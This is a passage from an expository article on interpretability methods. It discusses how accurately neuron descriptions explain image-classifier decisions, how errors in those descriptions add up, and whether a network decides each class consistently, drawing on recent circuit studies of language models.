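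Such a mix is convenient for a rationale because it can be substituted directly into the weighted sum that produces the class scores. Suppose the feathers neuron in the gull network is really 0.9 × feathers + 0.4 × foam, the water neuron is 0.8 × open water + 0.5 × foam, and each neuron favours gull over plane with a weight of 2. Foam then has a weight of 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8, which equals the weight of feathers (2 × 0.9) and exceeds that of open water (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). A rationale with one label per neuron would omit foam.

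The substitution is only as accurate as the fit between predicted and real activations, which is still poor. In the last layers of ResNet-50, activations predicted from the mixes had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network. On a scale where 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average activation and 1 means no disturbance, the mixes scored 0.073 and the older methods at most 0.022. Averaging over a class probably reduces the error, because errors on individual photographs partly cancel, but an error specific to gulls will remain in the average for gulls. Better descriptions or a better simulator would help, but Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

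### Neurons with several meanings

A weighted mix can handle a neuron that responds to unrelated things if the word list contains all of them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the description into several free-text ones, for neurons in language models. GPT-4o reads the passages that most activate a neuron, writes a broad description, and breaks it into single conditions. A clustering program groups the conditions with similar meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group up to five times. Another model predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and NeuronScope keeps the version that gives the best predictions.

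By this count, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had about 5 meanings each, and those in two smaller models had between 2 and 2.5. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.1. The resulting correlations were between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer.

The counts may be too high, because some of the meanings overlap. One neuron's descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), the names of towns with notable institutions, and town names in general. These look more like three attempts at one description than three meanings. Liu and colleagues also start from high-activation text, so they could still miss a meaning that appears only at moderate activations, like the dogs in the skiing neuron.

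Splitting a description into alternatives also makes it harder to combine with others. If a neuron responds to feathers or pine needles, we need to know how much of its contribution came from each. In photographs of gulls, probably nearly all of it came from feathers, so knowing the class often settles the ambiguity. This helps less when both features appear in the same photographs. If a neuron responds to feathers and foam, and contributes an average of 1.8 points in favor of gull over plane, we have to sort the gull photographs by what activated the neuron before we can divide the 1.8 points between feathers and foam.

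### Neurons that respond to something missing

Suppose a neuron receives a positive signal from a detector of white surfaces and a negative signal from a detector of rivets, so it is active on white things without rivets. Its top images might show gulls, swans and bed sheets, and people would reasonably describe it as "white surfaces". That description leaves out the negative signal from rivets, which makes the neuron useful for telling gulls from planes. People can't see this effect in the top images because those images contain no rivets.

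Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked for such neurons in real classifiers. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patches came from the images that activated the neuron least, from those that activated it most, or from random images. These are the average activations afterwards:

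| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pasting the least activating patches over the corner of an image suppressed most of the neuron's response, even though whatever had excited the neuron was usually still in the picture. Covering the corner was not itself the cause, because a random patch barely changed the response.

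Hesse and colleagues then examined neurons important for particular classes. Several responded both to features of one dog breed and to the absence of features from a similar breed. For example, parts of a Leonberger reduced the activity of a neuron important for border collies. They describe this pattern as recurring and give examples, but no count. If it is common, descriptions based on top images leave out the information most useful for distinguishing similar classes.

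A weighted mix may not describe these neurons accurately either. Many networks set negative activations to zero, and Oikarinen and Weng fitted their mixes to the activations after that step. Hesse and colleagues point out that a concept suppressing the neuron then looks the same as one with no effect on it.

One proposed fix is to also describe what the images that activate a neuron least have in common, using activations from before the network sets negative values to zero. Another is to trace the score for a class on images of other classes. For example, tracing the gull score on photographs of planes can reveal that rivets lower it, which photographs of gulls can't.

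They showed why this matters in practice with pictures of skin lesions. They added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones, so the network learned to rely on the patch. An existing correction, which penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign", raised accuracy on patch-free images from 51 to 77 percent. But when the researchers put patches on the malignant images, the corrected network recognised only 17 percent of them, because it still took the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising both kinds of evidence raised accuracy on patch-free images to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained without the bias. It raised recognition of the patched malignant images to only 43 percent, which suggests that some of the bias remained. The extra tracing roughly doubled the computation with two classes, and the amount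 grows with the number of classes.

### Descriptions that change with the images

A neuron's description also depends on the images used to produce it. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran CLIP-Dissect on the same neurons with between 100 and 50,000 images. One neuron was labeled "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "sculpture", "reptiles" or "python", depending on the number of images.

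To measure this instability, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They drew images at random from the original collection, allowing repeats, until they had a new collection of the same size. They did this 100 times, used each new collection to describe every neuron, and counted how often each neuron received each label. The table gives averages for three image classifiers.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
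|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, frequency of top label | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| CLIP-Dissect, labels needed for 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Network Dissection, frequency of top label | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| Network Dissection, labels needed for 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead of one. Starting with the most frequent label, their program adds labels until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They also prove a minimum probability that the set contains the right label. The right label can be missing only if it came up in at most 5 runs. If each run independently had even a one-in-three chance of finding it, the chance of it coming up so rarely would be less than one in a billion. The formula in their theorem gives much lower guarantees, about 95 percent if each run has a 2 percent chance of error and only 44 percent if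 the chance is 5 percent.

The theorem requires that the right label be on the list of candidates and that it truly match the neuron better than every other candidate by some minimum margin. Near-synonyms such as "slogan" and "signage" may not differ by that much. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images and would share any bias in them. For example, the neuron that responds to an Eared Grebe's neck could get the label "red eye" in every run.

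The right label for a neuron is often missing from the fixed word lists. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose new labels based on how earlier ones scored. An image generator draws five pictures for each proposed label, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the model also tries a more general label. In one case, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25 percent of the concepts it found were not on the fixed lists. For the neurons those concepts describe, the theorem's first condition fails, and resampling would not help.

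Ji and colleagues also test labels on generated images, but use the test to reject bad labels. For each candidate label, they measure the share of generated images on which the neuron is more active than on 99 percent of real images. One neuron in their ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both based on the images that activated it most. "Curly dense coat" scored 98 percent and "small round beards" scored 26 percent. Generated images can also separate features that usually occur together, because researchers can ask an image generator for a red eye on some other bird.

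In ResNet-50, their labels averaged 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect. Some of that advantage arises because the program discards every label that scores below the initial average, then recalculates the average. Without the checking step, the score was 73 percent, which is the fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. Discarding a bad label is sensible, but its neuron still contributes to the class scores, so the rationale has to indicate that part of a decision has no description.

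High scores on generated images also don't show that a label covers everything the neuron responds to. "Curly dense coat" would score well even if the neuron responded just as strongly to ski slopes. LINE's results suggest that this is a real limitation. Its labels for ResNet-50 separated generated images of the concept from other images almost perfectly, but on real images, the correlation between how well an image fitted the label and how active the neuron was averaged only about 0.08, compared with 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect.

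### How errors add up

Suppose a rationale uses ten neuron descriptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The chance of at least two errors is about 62 percent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the ten descriptions probably come from the same images, word list and language model. The chance that all ten are right would be 80 percent if they were always right or wrong together, and zero if exactly two were always wrong. The expected number of errors is two in every case.

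Counting wrong descriptions is a poor way to judge the rationale, though, because some neurons contribute more than others. Suppose the ten neurons contribute 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points to gull's lead over plane, for a total of 10. The rationale is wrong about 3 percent of the lead if the descriptions of the two smallest contributors are wrong, but 60 percent if those of the two largest are.

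If we have time to check two descriptions and correct any errors, the chance that all ten are right rises from 11 to 17 percent, whichever two we choose. But the expected number of correctly described points rises from 8 to 9.2 if we check the two largest contributions, and only to 8.06 if we check the two smallest. It therefore makes sense to start with the largest contributions and continue until the remainder is too small to matter. This works only if a few neurons provide most of the lead, because if hundreds contribute about equally, even ten perfect descriptions will explain very little of it.

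Errors in neuron descriptions are more serious when the neurons' contributions oppose each other. If one neuron adds 6 points to gull's lead over boat and another subtracts 5, the lead is only 1 point. A wrong description of the second neuron then misexplains 5 points, five times the lead. Opposing contributions like these are likely with similar classes, where much of the evidence supports both.

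Most scores for description methods give every neuron equal weight, however little it affects the classifier's decisions. For a rationale, it would be more useful to know how accurate the descriptions are for the neurons that contribute most to a given contrast, on photographs of the two classes involved. A method's descriptions of these neurons could be much more or less accurate than its average.

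### Replacing neurons with better units

All these repairs keep the neuron as the unit to describe. But nothing in training encourages a network to keep each idea in its own neuron, so other researchers look for units that are easier to describe.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds such units into the network. It starts with B-cos image classifiers, in which each layer's output is exactly its input multiplied by weights that depend on that input, with no added constants. Partway through the network, it inserts a sparse autoencoder that re-expresses the activations using a few of its 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts. The later layers receive only this re-expressed version, so every class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. An ordinary network allows this exact breakdown only at its last layer. Each concept's activation is likewise the sum of contributions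 from the pixels, so a heatmap can show exactly how much each pixel contributed.

The sum is exact for each picture, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the picture changed. Suppose a concept's weight always equals its activation. At an activation of 3, the concept contributes 9. Halving the activation reduces the contribution to 2.25, not the 4.5 that a fixed weight would give. The weights also differ from picture to picture, so explaining a whole class still requires averaging over many pictures.

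Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked their measure of each concept's contribution by deleting concepts, starting with the largest contributor. The class score and the network's accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance. In one middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts are essential to the network but may not explain much about why it chose one class over another.

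The units do seem easier to understand. In a study, 38 volunteers found the concepts far more interpretable than the channels of the original B-cos network. The modification reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percent. A larger drawback is that the explanation applies only to the modified network, so someone who needs to explain an ordinary classifier already in use would have to replace it.

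FaCT's better units make the contributions exact, but its concepts also have no names, and naming them still introduces errors. When the network mistook a picture of basketball for volleyball, the researchers found four concepts that supported both classes. From the images, they described these as balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs. CLIP-Dissect named the last two "rugby" and "flexible", even after the researchers picked the best of its top three suggestions for each. It named a concept that supported only basketball "basketball", which doesn't help explain why the network would choose that class.

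Concept bottleneck models deal with naming by first scoring a list of named concepts and then calculating the class from those scores. They too require at least a new final stage, and it is hard to tell whether their explanations are good. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two such models gave the better explanation for an image. All three judges agreed on only 31 percent of the 900 comparisons. A panel of five AI models, developed to replace the human judges, matched clear human preferences 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Both kinds of judge saw the image, the prediction and the explanation, but not the workings of the network, so the benchmark measures how plausible an explanation seems.

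Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, provide names without changing the classifier. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each part of an image, usually on a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The program then looks for a pattern of neuron activations to go with each phrase, so that at every position

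activations ≈ s₁ × pattern 1 + s₂ × pattern 2 + … + s₂₅ × pattern 25

where s₁ to s₂₅ are CLIP's scores. Earlier methods learned both the patterns and the scores, and left people to work out what each pattern meant. Here the names come first. For a new image, the program keeps the patterns and calculates how strongly each is present from the classifier's own activations.

Akash and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet classes, scoring how well inserting the top concepts restored a prediction and how much deleting them weakened it, with higher scores better for both. Their method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. The best method without names, FACE, scored 0.952 and 0.939, so the named concepts did slightly worse on deletion. On photographs of diseased retinas, the named concepts also did better on deletion, scoring 0.954 against 0.863. When the program learned the scores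 instead of taking them from CLIP, deletion on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507.

That drop suggests that CLIP's scores help the program find patterns that the classifier uses, but it doesn't show that the names are right. The pattern for "pointy ears" might respond to the whole head, since CLIP's scores for ears will be high there too. Deleting that pattern would still damage the prediction. The experiment in which people used neuron descriptions to decide which neurons to switch off had the same weakness. As in TEXTER, the phrases also come from a language model that is given the class, so they will tend to sound sensible whatever the classifier uses.

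The percentages that accompany each name give a concept's share in reconstructing the activations, and a concept could have a large share without affecting the class score. The patterns and their strengths can't be negative, and the percentages have no sign, so the percentages can't show evidence against a class. For a classifier that ends in a weighted sum, multiplying each pattern by the difference between two classes' weights would fix this fairly easily. But each class has its own 25 phrases and its own patterns, so "open water" could mean one thing for gulls and another for boats. Comparing the two classes would require a single vocabulary for both.

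## Does the classifier decide each class in one consistent way?

A rationale for "gull" could be false even if every neuron in the gull network had a perfect description, because the network might not identify gulls in one consistent way. Every method that averages contributions over a class assumes that the network decides that class consistently.

The assumption is that one readable account can describe what drives the decision on all the inputs that the network assigns to a class. Whether it holds depends partly on how long an account we are prepared to read. Every classifier is consistent in the trivial sense that it applies the same weights to every picture, but a full list of the weights is just the network itself, and nobody could read it as an explanation.

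### One rationale, a few, or a list of cases

A single rationale might fit nearly every input in a class. A class might instead need a few rationales, each fitting a recognisable part of it, such as gulls in flight. Or any accurate account might be nearly as long as a list of individual cases, and then only local explanations would be true.

A network reuses its parts, which is the best reason to expect it to have a single rationale for each class. In a classifier that ends in a weighted sum, the last layer has one weight for each neuron and class, so a neuron that detects feathers has the same weight in the gull score whether the gull is on a beach or in the air. Training also strengthens features that help on many photographs more often than features that help on a few. If most pictures of gulls show feathers, the feathers neuron will probably end up contributing most of the gull score.

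A short list of rationales for each class is plausible because people define the classes and often put things that look different under one name. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a deep network that recognises some ships mostly by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. Averaging the heatmaps of all the ships highlights only the centre of the image, which isn't a part of a ship. Photographs also come in batches that share a background or a watermark. If a class consists of a few such clusters, a few rationales should cover it.

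The pessimistic view is that training rewards correct answers but doesn't limit how many different reasons a classifier can have for choosing a class. With 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer, many combinations can give the same class the highest score. Language models seem to work in a similar way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites earlier research which found that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. A classifier could also use a collection of heuristics to recognize gulls.

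### Two kinds of gull

Suppose that half of the gull network's gull photographs are close-ups, with activations of 2 for feathers and 0 for metal, water and sky. The other half show distant gulls over the sea, with activations of 0.5 for feathers, 0 for metal, 1 for water and 2 for sky. These are the contributions to the gull score:

| Photographs | Feathers | Metal | Water | Sky | Gull score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
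| Close-ups | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant gulls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Feathers supply all 4 points of the gull score in close-ups, but only 1 of the 4 in photographs of distant gulls. The average is 2.5 points, but concluding from it that the network chooses gull mainly because of feathers would understate their role in the close-ups and be wrong about the distant gulls. The gull score is 4 for both kinds of photograph, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

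Ablating the feathers neuron, or switching it off, shows the difference. All three class scores for a close-up gull are then 0, so the classes tie. A distant gull still scores 3 for gull, 1 for plane and 2 for boat, so the network still classifies it as a gull. A report of only the average result would say that switching off feathers removes the clear decision for half of the gulls. Readers could easily conclude that feathers matter moderately for every gull, when the neuron is necessary for classifying close-ups but not distant gulls.

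Contrasts have the same problem. A close-up's lead of 4 over plane comes entirely from feathers, while a distant gull's lead of 3 comes from water (2) and feathers (1). The average lead is 3.5, of which feathers supply 2.5, so the summary is again "mainly feathers".

The weights are the same for both kinds of photograph. For a network with four neurons, we could print the weights and let readers work out how it decides. A real classifier has far too many neurons for that, so an explanation has to select the ones that matter, and which ones matter depends on the photograph.

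### Horses, aeroplanes and cartons

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) to find such differences in real classifiers. It first uses Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to make a heatmap for each image of a class, showing which pixels contributed to the class score. A clustering program then groups similar heatmaps and indicates how distinct the groups are. A person looks at each group and works out what its heatmaps have in common.

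Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups for the class "horse" in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. In one group, the classifier's evidence was a horse and its rider. In another, it was wooden hurdles and other typical horse-riding surroundings. In the other two, it was a source tag, a small copyright line on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

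This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a neural network. The researchers also trained a deep network on the same pictures. It relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But SpRAy revealed a different problem in this network. It accepts only square images, so the pictures needed padding along their borders, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use the padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and changing it strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

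These results show that a classifier can use separate strategies within one class and that people can easily overlook them. The results are less useful for counting those strategies. The two source-tag groups differ only in whether the photograph is upright or wide, so a description in words would give both the same rationale. A heatmap records only where the evidence is, so a program that compares heatmaps may rate two gulls with the same feathers as quite different if they are in opposite corners of the picture.

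In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by grouping images by the relevance of each neuron instead of each pixel. For each class, they fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the images' lists of neuron relevances. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a typical way of reaching that class.

In ImageNet classifiers, the researchers found separate prototypes for different kinds of hen, for polar bears in different habitats, and for flamingos photographed from different distances. Some prototypes came from mistakes in the training labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". In the class "carton", the most characteristic evidence was a Chinese watermark. Another group of carton photographs showed cats sitting in the boxes, and the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". This group got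 its own prototype once the researchers allowed more prototypes.

Examples like these are the best argument for a short list. We would learn more about "carton" from a sentence about watermarks and a sentence about cats than from any average of the two. But the researchers had to choose the number of prototypes, and their tests do not clearly support a large one. With more prototypes, the fit to the data was closer, but the prototypes also changed more when the researchers refitted them on different subsets of the images.

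Using more prototypes per class did not significantly improve faithfulness. To measure it, Dreyer and colleagues took the prototype nearest to each image, switched off the neurons it ranked highest, and recorded how far the class score fell. If a class really contained several sharply different strategies, the nearest of many prototypes should identify the important neurons better than one general prototype does. It did for the first few neurons removed, but after that, a few prototypes seemed to work better than many. Plausibly, the classifier relies on much of the same evidence across images in most classes, with some variation. The scores are averages, though, so a few classes like "carton" could have quite separate strategies without affecting them much.

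### Moving an explanation from one group to another

Clusters show that the evidence varies. To find out whether it varies enough to need more than one explanation, we can test the explanation that fits one group of inputs on another group. Rai and colleagues did this with language models.

One of their four tasks is to complete a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone, after an opening that mentions Mary and John. The correct answer is "Mary". Rai and colleagues wrote variants that kept the task the same but added a third person, changed the word order or replaced the names with letters. Across the four tasks they had 32 variants. For each one, they looked for a circuit containing the 5 percent of the model's connections that mattered most, and scored it with this formula:

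faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) ÷ (m(whole model) − m(baseline))

Here m is a contrast, the gap between the scores of the correct answer and a wrong one. The baseline is the model running on activations from an altered prompt that lacks the information it needs. A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the model's whole contrast and 0 if it does no better than the baseline.

The researchers then ran each circuit on other variants of the same task and compared it with the circuit found for that variant. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants, within sampling noise. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some of the failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects, each in a box, and asks what is in one of the boxes. The circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions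 about the eighth.

The 7 failures in both directions are the strongest evidence that a model handles variants of one task differently. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because the mechanism for one variant may contain the mechanism for the other, or the two may only share some parts.

Rai and colleagues also showed why a good score on mixed data is not enough to establish that a model handles all of the data in one way. The circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two have little in common. They then looked for a single circuit of the same size, using an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the specialised circuits on their own tasks. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits.

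This did not happen with every mixture and every search method, but it is a warning for anyone who writes a rationale. An account that listed feathers, water and sky could pass a test on all the gull photographs together, and readers would not learn that the classifier relies on feathers alone in the close-ups.

### Which neurons recur?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured a further difficulty with rationales made from neuron descriptions. They studied five language models and, for each of 1,000 examples of a task, listed the 10 percent of units that mattered most. They then calculated what share of the units on each list appeared on at least half of the lists.

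When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the large components that make up each layer, the median was 89 percent by one measure of importance and 78 percent by another. When they were single neurons in the MLP blocks, it was about 4 percent by both. The same model on the same task therefore looks very consistent or hardly consistent at all, depending on the size of the units.

The large components also recurred across unrelated tasks, so they reveal little about any one task. Switching off the ones for a given task damaged performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off those for the other tasks did, or 5.4 points more with the other measure of importance. The neurons were much more specific to their task, but they rarely recurred.

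If neurons in image classifiers behave the same way, a rationale that names particular neurons will miss most of what happens on any one photograph. This is the best evidence for the list of cases, but it isn't conclusive. Several neurons may respond to the same thing, and a different few of them may reach the top 10 percent on each example, so the neurons would vary while the explanation in words stayed the same. Li and Subramani also found that the few recurring neurons were important for most of the tasks, since switching them off did clearly more damage than switching off random ones.

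### Many circuits, one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a clear case in which language models used different parts to carry out the same computation. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. They sorted the words into four frequency bands, added a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, for a total of 75.

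The circuits for different bands looked specialised mostly because of the search, not because of the words. In the largest model, these circuits had an average overlap of 0.37 (the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit). When the researchers extracted a circuit twice from the same band, using fresh prompts, the overlap was only 0.39.

To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97 percent of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, 81 percent carried over. In all the models except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of what the common connections lacked.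 They also copied the internal state of these models from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. At least 94 percent of the time, the model gave the answer that belonged to the copied state.

Makou and colleagues would have got the same results if their method could never find separate mechanisms, so they also tested it where they knew the answer. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the networks, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under the same rule.

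This does not contradict the failures that Rai and colleagues found, because the two groups changed different things. A model could easily use the same procedure to copy rare and common words, yet use different procedures to look up the first and the eighth item in a list. Rai and colleagues' task most similar to copying was completing a repeated sequence, and all nine of its pairs worked in both directions. Makou and colleagues argue only that a difference in structure is too little evidence for a difference in mechanism. Both groups settle the question by running each circuit on the other circuit's inputs.

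The copying experiment makes one-way failures look less significant. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. All the circuits that Rai and colleagues compared contained the same share of connections, so size alone cannot explain their 86 one-way results. But a harder variant may still need some connections that an easier one doesn't, so the 7 failures in both directions deserve more weight.

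For gulls, the equivalent of word frequency might be the brightness of the photograph. Brightness could affect which of several feather detectors is most active without affecting the rationale, but the distance to the bird could affect the rationale too.

### More than one explanation of the same decisions

Even if one account fits all the inputs, others may fit them equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could combine "at least one is true" with "not both are true", or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately.

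The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps that matched its neurons' activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and intervening on parts of the network to see whether they behaved accordingly. Both procedures passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

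Something similar happens in larger networks. In a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few small layers alone. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes the sentence about Mary and John. They found one circuit that did the task perfectly with every other connection switched off. They then searched for another, penalising any overlap with the first, and found one that also did the task perfectly. Each circuit had more than 1,100 connections, and they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 percent.

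The penalty pushed the circuits to differ, so the 4.1 percent shows how different two working circuits can be, not how different they usually are. Also, a search through tens of thousands of connections may find a circuit that works when everything else is off but contributes little when the whole model is running. Chen and colleagues checked that each circuit matters in the whole model by removing it. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names.

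A class can have several valid explanations and still satisfy the consistency assumption, which requires only that at least one account hold across the class. But we should then be careful about calling any one of them "the" rationale. Méloux and colleagues point out that, for practical purposes, it may be enough for an explanation to predict what the network does and help us control it. On that view, we need to choose between two accounts only if they disagree about some input or intervention, which we can then test. If they agree on every input, either will predict the decisions, but we couldn't call either one the only correct description of the mechanism.

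### How to test the assumption

The studies of language models suggest a test that would also work for an image classifier, applied to one class and one rival class at a time.

1. Collect the inputs that the network assigns to the class, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. For each remaining input, calculate every neuron's signed contribution to the contrast with the rival class.
3. Group the inputs whose contributions are similar. As a control, also divide them at random into the same number of groups.
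4. Fit an account of a fixed length to each group, for example the five neurons that best preserve the contrast when all the others are switched off.
5. Assign the test inputs to the groups, and score each account on its own group and on all the others. The score is the share of the contrast that the account preserves.
6. Calculate the shortfall when the account for group A is used on group B. This is the score of B's own account on B minus the score of A's account on B.
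7. Estimate the noise with a bootstrap. Resample B's test inputs twice, and record how much the score of B's own account differs between the two samples. Do this 2,000 times and take the value that 95 percent of the differences stay below.
8. Do the same for A, and count the transfer from A to B as a failure if the shortfall is greater than the larger of the two noise levels.

Rai and colleagues used the same formulas for the shortfall and the noise. Their noise levels had a median of 5.6 percentage points but ranged from 1.3 to 21.9, so a shortfall of 10 points would be convincing for some groups and meaningless for others.

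In the gull network, suppose an account may contain only one neuron and the rival class is plane. The best account is then "feathers" for the close-ups and "water" for the distant gulls.

| Account | Score on close-ups | Score on distant gulls |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Water | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

Using "feathers" for the distant gulls gives a shortfall of 0.33, and using "water" for the close-ups gives a shortfall of 1. Both shortfalls exceed the noise of a few percentage points, so both transfers fail, and no one-neuron rationale is true of the whole class. But if an account may contain two neurons, "feathers and water" scores 1 on both groups. Any test of consistency should therefore state how long the accounts were, because an account that includes every neuron can never fail. The close-ups contain no water, so the two-neuron rationale would have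 to be worded "feathers, water or both".

We would reject the assumption if accounts fitted on each of two groups failed on the other, even when the accounts were as long as anyone would want to read. These failures would also have to be clearly larger than those between the random groups, and persist when we refit the accounts on fresh inputs. Refitting matters because the bootstrap covers only the choice of test inputs, and a different sample in step 4 might have produced a different account. Makou and colleagues checked for this by extracting circuits again from new prompts in the same band, and found that accuracy stayed within 2 percent of the original.

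If every transfer succeeds, one rationale is enough for the class, at least for this rival. If transfer succeeds in only one direction, the rationale that works on both groups is the natural candidate for the whole class.

If accounts fail to transfer in both directions, the class may have a few rationales or many. We can find out which by repeating the test with more and more groups. If the scores on the test inputs stop improving after three or four groups, a short list of rationales is enough. If they keep improving until each group contains only a handful of photographs, there may be no better explanation than a list of cases. The groups themselves are not evidence of separate strategies, because a clustering program will divide any set of inputs. If the gull photographs ranged smoothly from close-ups to distant views, the program would still divide them, and accounts from opposite ends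 would still fail to transfer.

Forming the groups is probably the weakest step. Rai and colleagues tried it on the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, without giving the program labels for the variants. The program mostly separated the variants in all seven cases. But the circuits for its groups clearly matched the variants in only four cases and matched more weakly in a fifth. Random groups also showed a boundary in two cases. For the other pairs, the program's groups were not consistently better than random ones. The test could therefore miss an inconsistency because it grouped the inputs badly.

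Counting the neurons that the groups' accounts share can mislead in either direction, though it would be a much easier way to test the assumption. If the gull network had two copies of the feathers neuron, as in the earlier example, one group's account might include one copy and another group's account the other. We would then reject the assumption because the overlap was zero, even though swapping the accounts would change nothing. Two accounts can also share nearly all their neurons but differ in the one that matters most. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that circuits which shared many components with a circuit already identified by hand did not always reproduce the model's behaviour.

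Measurements from language models support this. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 when both transfers succeeded, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when both failed. The drop to 0.45 is too small to diagnose any particular pair. Li and Subramani found that two ways of measuring importance produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits for different tasks, found with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56.

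Interchangeable neurons can still cause problems in a transfer test. If one feathers neuron responded only to close-ups and another only to distant birds, their accounts would fail to transfer even though both would use the same description, "feathers". Neurons with the same description should therefore count as one before the accounts are fitted, provided the description is right.

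## How to test whether a written rationale is true of the classifier

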